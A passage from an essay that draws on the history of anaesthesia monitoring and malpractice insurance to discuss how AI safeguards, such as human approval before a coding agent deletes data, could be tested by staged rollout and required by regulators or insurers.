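None of this trial evidence concerns the capnometer, which reveals a tube in the oesophagus sooner than an oximeter does. Cochrane also points out that the trials took place in countries with high standards of anaesthesia and nursing, and that oximetry might help more where care is less thorough. If some of the injuries attributed to breathing problems in the early 1980s were really caused by undiagnosed heart problems, the closed-claims reviewers overestimated what the monitors could prevent, and part of the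 later fall in respiratory claims was due only to better diagnosis.

The replies justify using the monitors, but they don't support the 31.5% figure. Both devices detect dangerous events early, and lack of oxygen undoubtedly kills. The monitors probably prevented some deaths, though nobody has shown how many. Duncan and Cohen compared them to a car's speedometer, which most people accept as an aid to safe driving although no study is ever likely to prove that it prevents accidents.

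The money and time that such an aid takes still matter. Duncan and Cohen calculated from the Harvard figures that anaesthetists had to monitor 77,519 patients to avert one accident, whereas 1,592 women in their fifties needed mammography to save one life. (They counted 11 accidents before the standards, but the correct number is 10, which raises the first figure to about 87,000.) Monitoring that many patients may still be worthwhile, because a hospital can use the same oximeter on thousands of them. It would not be if each use took an hour of somebody's time, as some AI safeguards might.

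By the time anyone analysed the data, American researchers could no longer compare monitoring with no monitoring. Eichhorn writes that people recognised in the late 1980s that there would never be a controlled trial of the standards, partly because it would need so many patients and partly because leaving a group of them unmonitored would be unethical. Later researchers have been more cautious. *Preventing Respiratory Depression*, an editorial on the claims study in which reviewers judged 97% of injuries preventable, accepts that continuous monitoring would probably prevent many catastrophes, but adds that "major trials are needed to determine what should be monitored and how".

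### Testing an AI safeguard

A project that reviews AI harms could easily repeat this history. Its reviewers might conclude that requiring human approval before any irreversible action would have prevented 40% of the harms they read about. If every company then introduced approval screens within a year, there would be no companies without them to use as a comparison. A before-and-after comparison would be even harder to interpret than Harvard's, because the companies would probably have changed their AI models too.

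Introducing a safeguard in stages is a practical way round this. Suppose a company supplies a coding agent to 60 businesses and wants to add an approval step before the agent deletes anything. It could choose by lot which 20 get the step in January, which 20 in April and which 20 in July. From January until July, some businesses have the safeguard and others do not, and all use the same version of the model. Every business eventually gets it, which makes the delay easier to justify, especially if the company could not have installed it everywhere at once.

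The outcome measured has to be harm, which in this example could be the number of deletions that left a business unable to restore its data within a day. The number of dangerous commands that the approval step caught would correspond to the Danish trial's 19-fold increase, and could rise just as sharply without anyone being better off. The company would also have to look for lost data the same way in both groups, for instance by comparing backups every night. If it relied on the approval step's own log, it would find more problems wherever the safeguard was running.

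Software has a big advantage over surgery here because it is used far more often. If an agent causes such a loss once in 10,000 tasks and the safeguard halves the rate, the company would need about 470,000 tasks in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few careless businesses accounted for most of the losses. A popular agent could still reach that number quickly, while a hospital would take decades.

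Some disasters would still be too rare to show whether a safeguard works, as they were in anaesthesia. A company can only rehearse its response to these. It could stage a harmless but realistic emergency, such as a test account that shows signs of suicidal intent, and record whether a trained person responds and how long it takes. This tests the response as well as detection, but it cannot show whether the response would have saved anyone.

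A trial should also record what people do with the warnings. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care units in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment. An employee who approves 200 harmless commands a day may well approve the 201st without reading it. A safeguard that works in its first month might therefore be useless by its sixth, so the trial has to run long enough to detect the decline.

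One successful trial would not show that a safeguard will continue to work, because companies keep replacing their AI models and a new one may be harder to monitor than the one in the trial. Oximeters did not have this problem, because haemoglobin absorbs light the same way now as it did in 1986. A safeguard that depends on monitoring a model's behaviour would need retesting when the model changes, but a lock that blocks deletions should remain effective for longer.

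### Who could require one

#### Professions and regulators

Anaesthetists wrote their own rules, and courts could treat those rules as the standard of care. No body has comparable authority over the people who deploy AI, such as those who run an airline's website or a school's cameras. An industry standards organisation could write a rule, but a company would have little reason to follow it unless a law, a court or an insurer required it to.

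A regulator can bind every company, including those that would never volunteer. It can also phase in a requirement, assigning start dates at random, to learn whether the rule works while introducing it. But regulation is slow. CSIS notes that Congress debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and that the main federal rules that resulted covered only narrow sectors. The ASA, by contrast, went from encouraging oximetry to requiring it in just over three years. A law that named a particular AI safeguard could be out of date before it took effect, which is a good reason to follow the ASA's wording and require a function instead.

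#### Insurers

In anaesthesia, insurers did much of the enforcement. Turpin describes schemes in about a dozen states. An Alabama insurer took 20% off the premium of anaesthetists who used both monitors and documented it, a Texas insurer raised its discount from 6% to 25%, and Louisiana's medical mutual required oximeters. In Massachusetts, a 20% discount was worth about $3,400 a year on the 1990 premium. Insurers could act without waiting for legislation, and they could drop a requirement that didn't save them money.

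CSIS finds the same pattern in other industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of local building rules. Car insurers fund the crash tests that have influenced vehicle design for decades.

But the anaesthesia record does not show that the discounts reduced claims. Colorado's insurer also reported fewer claims, though it only published guidelines and neither required anyone to follow them nor offered a discount. Anaesthetists everywhere were buying monitors at the time, so many of those who received a discount might have bought them anyway.

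AI insurers have a harder job because they cannot easily see whether a safeguard is in place. An oximeter sits beside the patient and its readings go on the chart, but CSIS reports that AI insurers often do not know which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed controls exist. Customers may also become careless once they are insured, and those with the riskiest systems have the most reason to buy cover. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and concluded that most answers reflected opinions rather than data.

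For now, most insurers are excluding AI from their policies, which gives customers no guidance on what to fix. Some specialists go further. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. The limits are small, at $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify safeguards, so that insurers would not have to take a customer's word.

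Cyber insurance is the obvious precedent, and CSIS draws two different lessons from it. It credits underwriters with determining what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. But it also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers needed to make customers reduce their risk, as well as price it. Both can be true if insurers got companies to adopt the same safeguards without learning which ones worked. The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues support this reading, since insurers almost never received written findings about why a customer's defences had failed.

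An insurer also has limited reason to pay for a trial, because its competitors can use the result for free. Harvard's insurer and the JUA were in a better position than most, since each covered a large group of doctors in one place and kept much of the benefit when those doctors injured fewer patients. The closest match in AI might be a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored this, according to CSIS, which objects that captives do not make insurance easier for other companies to buy. But a captive could do what Harvard's insurer did and examine years of its owner's losses to find safeguards worth testing, provided that the owner lets outsiders see the results.

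Any insurer, captive or not, will concentrate on harms that cost it money. It has a strong reason to prevent the deletion of a database when that would lead to a large claim, but almost none to prevent a hiring tool from rejecting women who will never know why. Regulators will have to require safeguards against harms that don't cost insurers money.
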